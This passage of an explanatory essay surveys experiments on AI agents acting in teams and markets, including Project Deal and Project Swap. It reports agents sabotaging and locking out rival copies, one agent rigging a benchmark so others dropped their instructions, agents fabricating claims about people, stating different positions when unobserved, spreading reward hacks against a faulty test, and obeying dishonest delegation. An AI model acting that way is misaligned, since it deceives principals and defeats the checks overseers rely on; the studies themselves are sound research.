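Spreading out the facts hurt GPT-5.6-sol's teams most, widening the gap from 4 points to 36. Opus 5's teams trailed by a similar amount whether or not the facts were spread out, and missing information explains only part of their failures. In 80% of the cases they failed when the facts were spread out, at least one agent knew every relevant fact by the end. In 57%, the agent handling the patient knew them all when it took its last action. Often that agent booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's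 agents were more likely to suggest a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department.

Being able to talk did not reliably help. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5's silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time and its talking teams 69.5%. The silent agents could still pass on information by reading and writing shared patient notes.

In the last 25 scenarios, personal assistants for 4, 8 or 16 people arrange a joint food order, restaurant reservation or trip. One person makes a request that limits the others' options, such as to eat early because of medication. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as talking teams did, and silent teams rarely did.

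Much of this failure seems to come from timing. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request. But an agent doesn't see a message until its next turn, so it can place the order before reading the request. Depending on the model, the agent had seen the request before placing the order or booking only 47% to 67% of the time. Agents that had seen the request honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that had not.

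Agents often failed to honour the request even after reading it. In 65% to 77% of the team runs, at least one agent changed the shared order against the request, for instance by removing the item the person had asked for. Agents also made up facts about people. Opus 5 teams made at least one fabricated claim in 58% of runs. An example would be saying, with no information to support it, that another traveller had agreed to pay more. Opus 5 itself judged which claims were fabrications, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. They also could not establish that overrides or fabrications caused the poor results. Even so, a principal may be answerable for a false claim made by their agent.

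### Fixing the teams

For the shared budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that told the others what to do. Every version with a lead beat the leaderless team, including one in which the lead could only give advice. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, though the largest teams did not. For the software release, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead as with one when the researchers told them which fixes mattered most.

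The researchers told every agent in the clinic teams not to send urgent patients to any alternative to a same-day appointment, to act on information even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5's teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5's, which put both above their coordinators (84.3% and 74.2%). The coordinators did not get these instructions and might have improved with them too. The gain shows that at least part of the teams' failure came from not knowing which patients took priority, rather than from poor communication.

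Letting only one agent place the group order made almost no difference. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs with this change, the agents honoured the request in 47% of them, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the share to 73%. With Sonnet 5, the same check raised it from 30% to 62%.

These fixes differ in who could apply them. An employer can appoint a lead for its staff's agents, but strangers' agents have no common boss, and a buyer would not want to give its priorities to a coordinator that also serves the seller. The check for unread messages requires much less from everyone, and a food-delivery platform could impose it without knowing what any customer wants.

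### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Most of those disputes had a reasonable compromise, but Anthropic tested a case in which the agents could not all follow their instructions. It gave three copies of the same Claude model control of one codebase and told each to rewrite the program in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

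With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work while protecting and disguising their own, and in many runs one agent won by locking the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the test, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

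The 98% figure describes how the conflicts ended, but agents built on Mythos models often locked the others out first and reversed this later. In many of the successful truces, the agents worked out that their rivals were following conflicting orders rather than acting maliciously. They then apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to step in.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two accepted defeat and dropped their instructions. If the three had represented different people, two of those people would have had their instructions dropped without their knowledge. A truce between agents is therefore good for their principals only if the agents have the authority to make it or ask their principals before it takes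 effect.

The setting resembles an office more than a market, because all three agents had extensive control over the same machine, which unrelated companies would seldom give to each other's agents. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, and colleagues who share a project could easily give contradictory instructions. The agents' mistaken assumption of hostility could also arise among strangers, who have even less reason to trust each other.

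### Agents that think alike

Groups can also do badly when every agent makes the same sensible choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (November 2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave 16 agents one computing job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server had been out of order and came back able to complete six jobs per round, while the smaller one could complete two. An outdated status report still listed the larger server as down, but the agents saw a record of a job it had just completed. Nine jobs remained, with one round left.

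Nine agents complete eight jobs if seven choose the larger server and two choose the smaller, but only six if they all choose the larger one. Each agent then has a six in nine chance of success, although any one of them would have been certain to succeed by choosing the smaller server instead. Agents built on four of the five models still sent all or nearly all their requests to the larger server and completed about six jobs. Those built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9.

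The nine agents had identical prompts and could not see each other's choices, so each chose the larger server with the same probability. The best probability is about 74%, which gives an average of 7.4 completed jobs. Agents that are certain which server to choose are further from that probability than agents that are unsure. Telling two of the models how many competitors remained did not remove the crowding, which also occurred with models that reasoned at length before answering.

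Making the agents differ from one another did help two of the models. The researchers added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each agent got a different one. Across all 24 groups, each number appeared equally often in both versions.

| Average jobs completed, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
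|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

In a related test, Sol's agents mostly chose the smaller server when their number was high and never when it was below 0.7. When agents in a group had different numbers, a few of them chose the smaller server, as the group needed. When they shared a number, whole groups chose the same server, and seven of the 24 groups completed only two to four jobs. Haiku's agents ignored the number unless they were given an explicit rule for using it. With that rule, both Haiku and Sol reached 7.46.

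Crowding is a problem only when capacity is scarce and there is a deadline, as with concert tickets or the last appointments of the day. When only six jobs were left, or another round remained, groups that all chose the larger server still finished as many jobs as they could have.

Real representatives will not have identical prompts, because their principals differ. An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that small differences may not be enough. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 50 agents, each with its own travel history and a slightly different sensitivity to delay, choose between two roads every morning. A journey takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of agents on that road, so every journey takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly.

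When the researchers told every agent which road had been emptier the day before, journeys averaged 64 minutes. When they added a one-sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and might switch, about 96% of the GPT agents used the same road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road takes 95 minutes and could cut that to 26 by switching alone. The agents avoided the emptier road for 100 rounds because they expected many others to switch to it, which never happened. Claude and Gemini agents shifted in the same direction but did not settle on one road.

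Groups of people who saw the same messages stayed close to an even split between the roads. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Their travel time averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. If those agents had been driving on behalf of other people, delegating would have added 36 minutes a day to those people's travel. The advantage of choosing for oneself would shrink if more people did it, because they would fill the emptier road.

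When agents can keep retrying, they may overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Each extra request may improve an agent's own chances, but together the requests make the queue nearly useless. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a related failure in which agents told to keep their own electricity running draw too heavily on a shared reserve.

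Similarity causes problems both for copies that serve one owner and for agents that serve different people, because the problems depend only on whether the agents use similar models and information. A company that owns all nine agents can send seven to one server and two to the other. If the agents have different owners, the operator of the servers has to divide them, perhaps by giving each new arrival a number and a rule for choosing a server based on it.

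### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly may also develop habits as a group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a naming game. The program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same letter and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games. Its prompt mentions only one partner, not the wider group.

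With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter after about 15 rounds, with no leader and no instruction to agree as a group. Agents using the fourth model, the older Llama 2, took longer. Agents settled on some letters more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no preference for those letters at the start.

The researchers traced this bias using just two letters, Q and M. Agents built on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is statistically indistinguishable from even, so testing a single agent with an empty memory would not have shown the bias. They chose M 48.7% of the time on their second turn and 56.3% on their third. The bias came from how they reacted to failure: after two mismatches in a row, an agent copied its partner's latest letter 85% of the time if that letter was M, but only 45% of the time if it was Q. M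 therefore got slightly more matches, which led agents to choose it more often and produced still more matches.

Barrie and Törnberg argued that models could recognise a coordination game from their training data and repeat its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that every model they asked identified the game as one against a single opponent. Agents acting on that assumption would stick with the first letter that worked, so different pairs would get stuck on different letters and the group would never agree. This reply is fairly convincing about how the group reaches agreement, but the preference for M may still come from something in the training data.

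In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with pairs of words. Groups built on two of their models settled on "her" and groups built on the other two settled on "his", although single agents of all four had nearly the same initial preferences. Interaction sometimes reversed what single agents preferred. Chance mattered less as groups grew, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) likewise finds that the majority's influence stays about the same or grows slightly as groups grow from 20 agents to 500.

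A determined minority can change an established convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, and measured how many were needed to convert everyone else. The share ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter was in use. A company with many agents in a market might be able to shift the market's customs in the same way, if agents on all sides were as quick to copy. But the game rewards only matching. A seller's agent has a reason to resist a custom that costs its principal money, and these experiments do not test how well it would resist.

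In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Baronchelli explains why group behaviour matters more when agents have different principals. Each principal authorises its own agent's bargains, but nobody authorises the standard terms that emerge from thousands of them. An owner can change the instructions of its own copies if it dislikes their habits, but a customer who dislikes what has become normal in a market of other people's agents may have nobody to complain to.

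Agents can also go along with a group when they know better. Anthropic split the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts they all had favoured the wrong choice, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36% of the time.

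Agents also sometimes take a different position in public than in private. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play roles such as a junior and a senior researcher deciding whether to submit a paper. One agent stated its position publicly and again in an answer it was told would stay confidential. The two normally differed about 3% of the time. When the role made open disagreement risky, for instance because a grant depended on the other person, they differed about 40% of the time, with 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The confidential answer is not necessarily what the model "really" thinks, but a supplier would want to know if its agent softened its position in front of an important customer, particularly if nobody had told the agent to be deferential.

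### Cheating among copies with one owner

Teams of agents that write software usually work for one owner and read each other's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads in such teams. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code expected a wrong answer. An agent could be honest and either submit correct code that failed this test or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade.

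In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Many agents also cheated without seeing an example. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and were not told this.

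Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the test. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, but 82% copied one recorded as accepted.

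Vaid also built networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Three rounds after the first agents responded to it, the share of agents cheating had risen from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This happened on only one of the two problems that Vaid tried in the networks, and no agents cheated on the other.

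Models also differed in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in a study by Hu and colleagues, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat instead of waiting for one to occur.

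The finding applies to agents with different principals only if they can see that others broke the rules without being penalised. Rivals seldom read each other's code, but a marketplace might show which listings it has approved. If an approved listing breaks the rules, other sellers' agents could take the approval as permission to do the same. Vaid did not test this, and in a market the agents would also have a commercial reason to copy the listing. The owner of a team of agents has an advantage because it controls the record and can withhold the "accepted" label until the work has passed further checks.

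The benefits of sharing may carry over less well than the harms. Anthropic had 45 Claude agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, with a forum where they could compare notes. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computing. Half of the flaws the forum group found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. The forum agents also built tools and began to specialise. They could share everything because they had one owner and none lost by helping another. If competing security firms had sent them, each agent would have had reason to keep its discoveries to itself.

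### A town of 100 agents

All of these experiments test one kind of interaction at a time. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents earned wages and shopped, and some owned businesses where they could change prices and pay. They acted as residents and had no principals. The researchers accounted for every rupee over 91 runs, most of which lasted two simulated weeks.

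In one simulation, a twelvefold increase in tourist arrivals multiplied business revenue by 4.6. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each of those took in about three times as much. Total wages rose by only 3%, which is within the range of chance, so their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Owners changed only about 0.3% of the prices on their menus.

In a real town, busy restaurants would probably raise prices and compete for staff. The simulated owners could do both, but they used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions. This is partly because the design gave every item a starting price that stayed the same until somebody changed it. The researchers did not test whether reminding the owners that wages and prices could change would have been enough to make them act. Like the idle agents in the shared-budget scenarios, the owners may have left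 these powers unused because nobody told them to use them.

Money given directly to residents also went mostly unspent. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, which still held 96.7% of it nearly two weeks later. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. An agent that shops for a real person would have that person's needs and habits to work from, so this result is probably better evidence about using LLMs as stand-ins for consumers than about how agents would spend on someone's behalf.

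The length of a simulation can change its conclusion. After two weeks, the economy looked fixed, because the ranking of residents by wealth was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. Longer runs showed that the ranking was changing slowly, with a correlation of 0.83 in four runs of 12 weeks and 0.75 in a single run of 26 weeks.

Changing the model had a larger effect than any other change tested. Replacing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lowered the median resident's wealth by 23% and raised movement between wealth groups by 62%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any economic outcome, but with only six matched pairs of runs for each level of demand, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

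## Experiments with real people behind the agents

Simulations with invented preferences cannot test how well an agent understands a real person, but experiments with human principals can.

### Four copies of an office market

In Project Deal, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude trade their belongings over one week in December 2025. Anthropic turned each person's interview into a system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts. Software gave the agents turns in random order. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal in ordinary language, with no fixed format for offers.

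Four copies of the market ran side by side, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees later exchanged the goods traded in it. They did not find out which market was real, or how the markets differed, until after they had taken a survey about all four.

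In the real market, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. On average, each employee made two or three sales and as many purchases, at about $22 each. Two agents also arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog at no charge, and the visit took place. While setting it up, one of the agents apologised for a slow reply and blamed a house move that it had made up. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a person chatting online. The invention did no harm, but a seller whose agent invents facts about a car could end up in a legal dispute.

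In the survey, 46% of the employees said they would pay for a service like this. Anthropic did not run a fifth market in which the employees haggled for themselves, so the experiment does not show whether the agents got better prices than the employees would have. Some of the value may have come from getting rid of things that people would never have bothered to list.

### What a stronger agent was worth

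Employees differ in how much they have to sell and how much others want it, so comparing the average Opus user with the average Haiku user could mislead. Suppose Ana lists ten good books and Ben lists three old cables. In one market, Ana has Haiku and makes eight deals, while Ben has Opus and makes three, so Haiku looks far better. In the other market they swap models, and Ana makes ten deals with Opus while Ben makes one with Haiku. If we compare each person's own results across the two markets, both made two more deals with Opus.

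Economists call this an estimate with person fixed effects. It removes the effect of everything about a person that stays the same from one market to the next, such as their goods and instructions. The estimate depends on people who switched models, because those who had the same model both times provide no information about the difference between models. For prices, Anthropic applied the same idea to items, comparing what the same item sold for under different agents.

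The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price as the seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
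| Price as the buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

Two extra deals is a lot when the average employee made between five and six. The price differences are also large for goods with a median price of $12 and a mean of $20.05. An employee with an average number of sales and purchases would have been about $14 better off over the week with Opus, not counting the extra deals.

Some of the gain came from the agents' opening prices. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may overstate the effect, because they cover only completed sales and Opus may have found better opportunities. That matters for measuring haggling skill, but an agent that finds keener buyers is just as useful to the ruby's owner as one that argues well.

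When Opus agents sold to Haiku agents, the price averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. Those averages cover different goods, so the $5.55 gap overstates the extra cost of buying through Haiku, which is an estimated $2.45 for the same item.

Most of this advantage disappears if everyone has the better model. An Opus seller raises the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45, so replacing Haiku on both sides raises the price by only 23 cents. Suppose upgrading costs $5 a week. An employee who upgrades alone gains $14 on prices and keeps $9 of it. An employee who refuses while everyone else upgrades is $14 worse off than they would be with Opus. As in the prisoner's dilemma, everyone therefore upgrades and pays $5 for roughly the prices they started with.

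There is no sign in the deal counts that stronger agents found deals that weaker ones missed, which could still have left everyone better off. The agents made 782 deals across the four markets. The real market, where every agent was Opus, had 186, and the three that weren't real averaged slightly more, at 199. If Haiku agents had overlooked good trades, the two mixed markets should have had fewer deals. It seems more likely that Opus agents often got to a deal first. But these totals come from only four markets, and chance could easily move them by a dozen deals.

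### Why the losers may not notice

The employees had difficulty seeing the agent-quality gap, the difference in results between principals with stronger and weaker agents. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06, both close to the midpoint of 4. Averages on this scale can hide unfairness, because deals that are too good for buyers cancel out deals that are too good for sellers. But the employees' satisfaction with their deals also hardly differed, averaging 0.22 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale (p = 0.378).

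The survey also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker models didn't notice their disadvantage. But with so few people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. The satisfaction scores are also imprecise, and are compatible with a benefit of up to about 0.7 points. The disadvantage wasn't obvious, but some people may well have noticed it.

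Others may have noticed but not cared, since the money came from Anthropic and someone who wants a bicycle may be happy to get one for either $38 or $65.

Outside an experiment, the gap would be harder to spot. These employees could compare four sets of results, while someone selling a bicycle through an agent normally sees one price. If it's above the minimum they gave the agent, they have no particular reason to suspect that another agent would have got $27 more. A consumer group could measure the difference by sending several agents to bargain over the same goods, much as Anthropic did.

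Asking the principal to approve each deal might not help much. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude's coding agent. Some steps had more than one reasonable answer, and the researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. The analysts were experts working in their own field, whereas someone approving an agent's deal on a second-hand sofa will usually know less about the market than the agent does, and will have less time to think about it.

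### How well an agent knows its principal

Anthropic was struck by how well the agent that bought the duplicate snowboard had guessed its principal's taste. The agent got this difficult part right but didn't know that its principal already owned the same snowboard, because nobody had told it and it couldn't ask once trading began.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel that measured this kind of ignorance. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. In a chat of about five minutes, they told Claude what they liked to read, then sent an agent to a trading floor to pitch, haggle and swap with other people's agents. The aim was to send everyone home with a summer read they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books so that the researchers could compare this ranking with their agent's.

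The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent correctly predicted which book its principal would prefer in about 27 of them, compared with 22 or 23 for a coin toss. Such an agent gets about two choices in five wrong, though Anthropic may be right that the score is surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

Mistakes at that rate can spoil a market even if the agents trade perfectly. Suppose two people would each prefer the other's book, and their agents swap only if both believe the swap is an improvement. If each agent is right 61% of the time, independently of the other, the swap happens only 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61). If neither person wants to swap, the agents still do so 15% of the time (0.39 × 0.39). Better haggling would not change either figure. If each agent were right 80% of the time, 64% of the good swaps would happen and 4% of the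 bad ones.

The example overstates the problem, because an agent is more likely to be wrong about two books its principal likes almost equally, and that mistake does little harm. Still, Project Swap found the same pattern in its real trades. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants.

Books are a hard case because their value depends almost entirely on taste. An agent buying printer paper needs to know far less about its principal, so the quality of its bargaining probably matters more than the quality of the interview.

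A longer interview or access to a person's past purchases would presumably help. But the interview would take up time that the agent is supposed to save, and the purchase history would give the agent more private information that it might reveal to a counterparty.

### The model or the instructions

Some employees in Project Deal wanted a gentle negotiator, including one who thought it important that colleagues see him "as nice and not a haggler". Another employee told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". A third asked for the manner of a cowboy down on his luck, and his agent described wiping a tear from its eye while it bargained over a bicycle. Claude clearly followed instructions about style, but these examples don't show whether style affected the deals.

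Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more than other people's, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. A higher asking price might mean a better item. Suppose one seller asks $60 for a lamp, would accept $40 and gets $50, while another asks $30, would accept $20 and gets $25. The first earns $25 more, but both agents ended up halfway between the minimum and the asking price, so neither bargained better.

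When Anthropic accounted for asking prices in this way, the $6 difference shrank to about $1, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference well within the range of chance.

Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Each person gave the same instructions in all four markets, so Anthropic could not compare the same person's results under different instructions, as it did for different models. It instead compared people who gave aggressive instructions with people who gave gentle ones, who also differed in other ways, and the estimates are much less precise as a result. The p-value for aggressive buyers (0.778) implies a 95% margin of error of about ±$4 per item. Aggressive instructions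 could therefore have saved buyers $3 per item, more than the $2.45 they saved by having Opus.

Project Swap is a better test, because the researchers themselves could change the agents' instructions. They re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Anthropic again found that the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their experimental market, people wrote the instructions for buyers' and sellers' agents, which then negotiated for them. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly in the same setting, even though similar software had replaced many different human negotiators.

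The researchers also paired each agent with a range of counterparties, which separates agents that did well because of their instructions from those that happened to meet a weak opponent. Results varied with the person who wrote the instructions, and this mattered "as much as, and often more than, shared information or code". The writer's gender and personality helped to predict the results, even though the agents had no information about either. In some cases the pattern was the reverse of the one between human negotiators, so an agent does not simply copy its principal's strengths and weaknesses in negotiation.

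Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to give an agent instructions that match one's own goals, and find that some kinds of people have more of it than others. If they are right, people using the same model would not all be represented equally well. People who negotiate badly but write clear instructions would gain from delegating, while some good negotiators would lose their advantage.

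Anthropic acknowledges that its results are in some tension with these. Much of the disagreement comes from the experiments varying different things, so I doubt either side's data is wrong.

The findings of both experiments can be right, because the experiments varied different things. In Project Deal, people didn't write their own prompts. Claude interviewed everyone in much the same way, which removes much of the difference between people who write clear instructions and people who don't. Anthropic also looked at a single trait, aggressiveness, while Imas and colleagues captured everything that differed between writers. Researchers wrote the instructions for Project Swap's re-runs, and ordinary people's instructions might vary far more.

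Anthropic removed the effect of asking prices before judging whether instructions mattered, but an asking price is itself one of the most important instructions a seller gives. If any of the $26 difference came from bolder pricing rather than better goods, the person behind the agent did affect the result.

In the negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, all the agents used the same model, so differences in their results had to come from the prompts or from luck. Many entrants expected a ruthless agent to do best, according to MIT Sloan, but such agents tended to do worse. Instructions can therefore matter a great deal, even if telling an agent to be aggressive is a poor choice.

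Researchers could settle the question by having a few hundred people write their own instructions and running each set on both a strong and a weak model. If an interview evens out differences in machine fluency, companies that sell these agents could reduce inequality between their customers by asking them questions instead of offering an empty text box.

### Delegation and cheating

Instructions also determine what an agent does to other people on its principal's behalf. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants earned more money for reporting higher rolls of a die. A fair die averages 3.5, so reporting a six every time gains an average of 2.5 points per roll through lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had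 a machine report them and instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and how | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine, following rules that the participant set for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on examples that the participant chose | About half |
| A machine, given a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit | 12% to 16% |

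The less explicit participants had to be about lying, the more of them cheated. To cheat with rules, a participant has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a two. When setting a goal, they only have to move a dial towards profit, and can tell themselves that the machine decided the rest. The pattern was the same whether participants chose to delegate or had to, so dishonest people being keener to delegate does not explain the results.

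The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either an LLM or another person. Participants did not consistently ask LLMs to cheat more than they asked people to. But the LLMs were far more likely than people to obey fully dishonest instructions. Warnings against cheating reduced the LLMs' compliance, especially when they explicitly forbade cheating in the task at hand, but usually did not eliminate it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

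People usually give a representative agent a goal rather than a list of rules. The sellers in the pricing games were told to maximise profit, which is close to the end of the dial where most people cheated. A car owner who would never lie to a buyer's face about the car's accident history might happily tell an agent to get the best price it can, and never read what it writes. It is uncertain whether this would happen as often in a real sale. People in the die task didn't have to picture a buyer stuck with a bad car, and an owner who could be sued for a false claim has more reason to be careful.

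### Colleagues, strangers and larger sums

The participants in Anthropic's two markets work for an AI company. They are probably better than most people at telling Claude what they want, and their skill at this probably varies less, so a market open to the public might show larger differences between principals. They may also be easier to please. Of the 69 Project Deal participants, 52 finished the survey, and people who disliked the experience may have been less likely to finish it.

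The stakes were low, so it is hard to guess how large the gap between strong and weak agents would be elsewhere. Opus earned sellers extra money equal to about 13% of the average price, which would be about $1,300 on a $10,000 car. But someone selling a car will probably look up its value, compare offers and read the contract before signing, which limits how much a weak agent can lose. On the other hand, larger sums give the other side more reason to pay for a strong agent, which would increase the loss.

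Every agent in both experiments was a version of Claude, which may have made them unusually accommodating. One employee in Project Deal told her agent that it could buy itself a present for less than $5. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned the $5 limit in the same message. A tough seller would have asked for $4.99, but the seller's agent expressed delight that the balls were going to "a fellow Claude". An agent from another developer might not have shown the same loyalty, or might have had instructions to exploit such a slip. We also can't assume that a stronger model would keep its advantage in a more varied market. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how it would do against other companies' models.

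Anthropic also did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and warns that real ones may attract prompt injection and attempts to extract private information. In Project Vend, by contrast, Anthropic says mischievous employees goaded a Claude agent running a small shop into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. That agent used an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the comparison is not exact. But its customers could talk to it directly and keep trying until something worked, while nobody could intervene in Project Deal once trading had begun.

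## Companies run largely by AI agents

In Anthropic's office markets, each agent traded for one person, who had told it what to sell. Agents running a company would also decide what to sell, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and much of their work would be dealing with each other. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the coming years, describes a halfway stage in which many companies keep a human board and some human employees but have effectively no human managers.

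### What would be different

A shop owner who asks a chatbot about prices still runs the shop, and the owner's time limits how much the chatbot can do. An AI-run company would not have that limit. It could also add skilled workers almost at once, because another copy of a good AI engineer needs only computing power, while a human engineer takes years to train. The copies could work around the clock and close a deal in seconds. They could also share a memory, so that what one agent learns about a supplier is available to all of them.

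The most important difference from other companies may be that nobody reviews most decisions. Suppose a manager's review costs $100 per contract and prevents one mistake in every 1,000 contracts. If each mistake would cost the company $50,000, the review saves it an average of $50 per contract, so the company does better without it. If each mistake would also cost other people $100,000, the review saves $150 per contract in total, which is more than it costs, but the company still has no financial reason to pay for it.

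### The optimistic account

*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starts from the premise that AI workers can be copied. If Google had an AI as good as its best engineer, it could run a million copies, and it could also copy whole teams that work well together. Managers could be copied too. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI chief executive could review every code change and handle every negotiation. Staff would then stop pursuing their own aims at the company's expense.

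The copies would then report back to a central version, which would learn from everything they had seen. One good decision at the top can be worth billions, so Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for that central version alone. An AI-run company could also reproduce by copying its staff and methods into a new industry, which a successful human company can't do because it can't copy its people. Companies would then improve by natural selection much faster than they do now.

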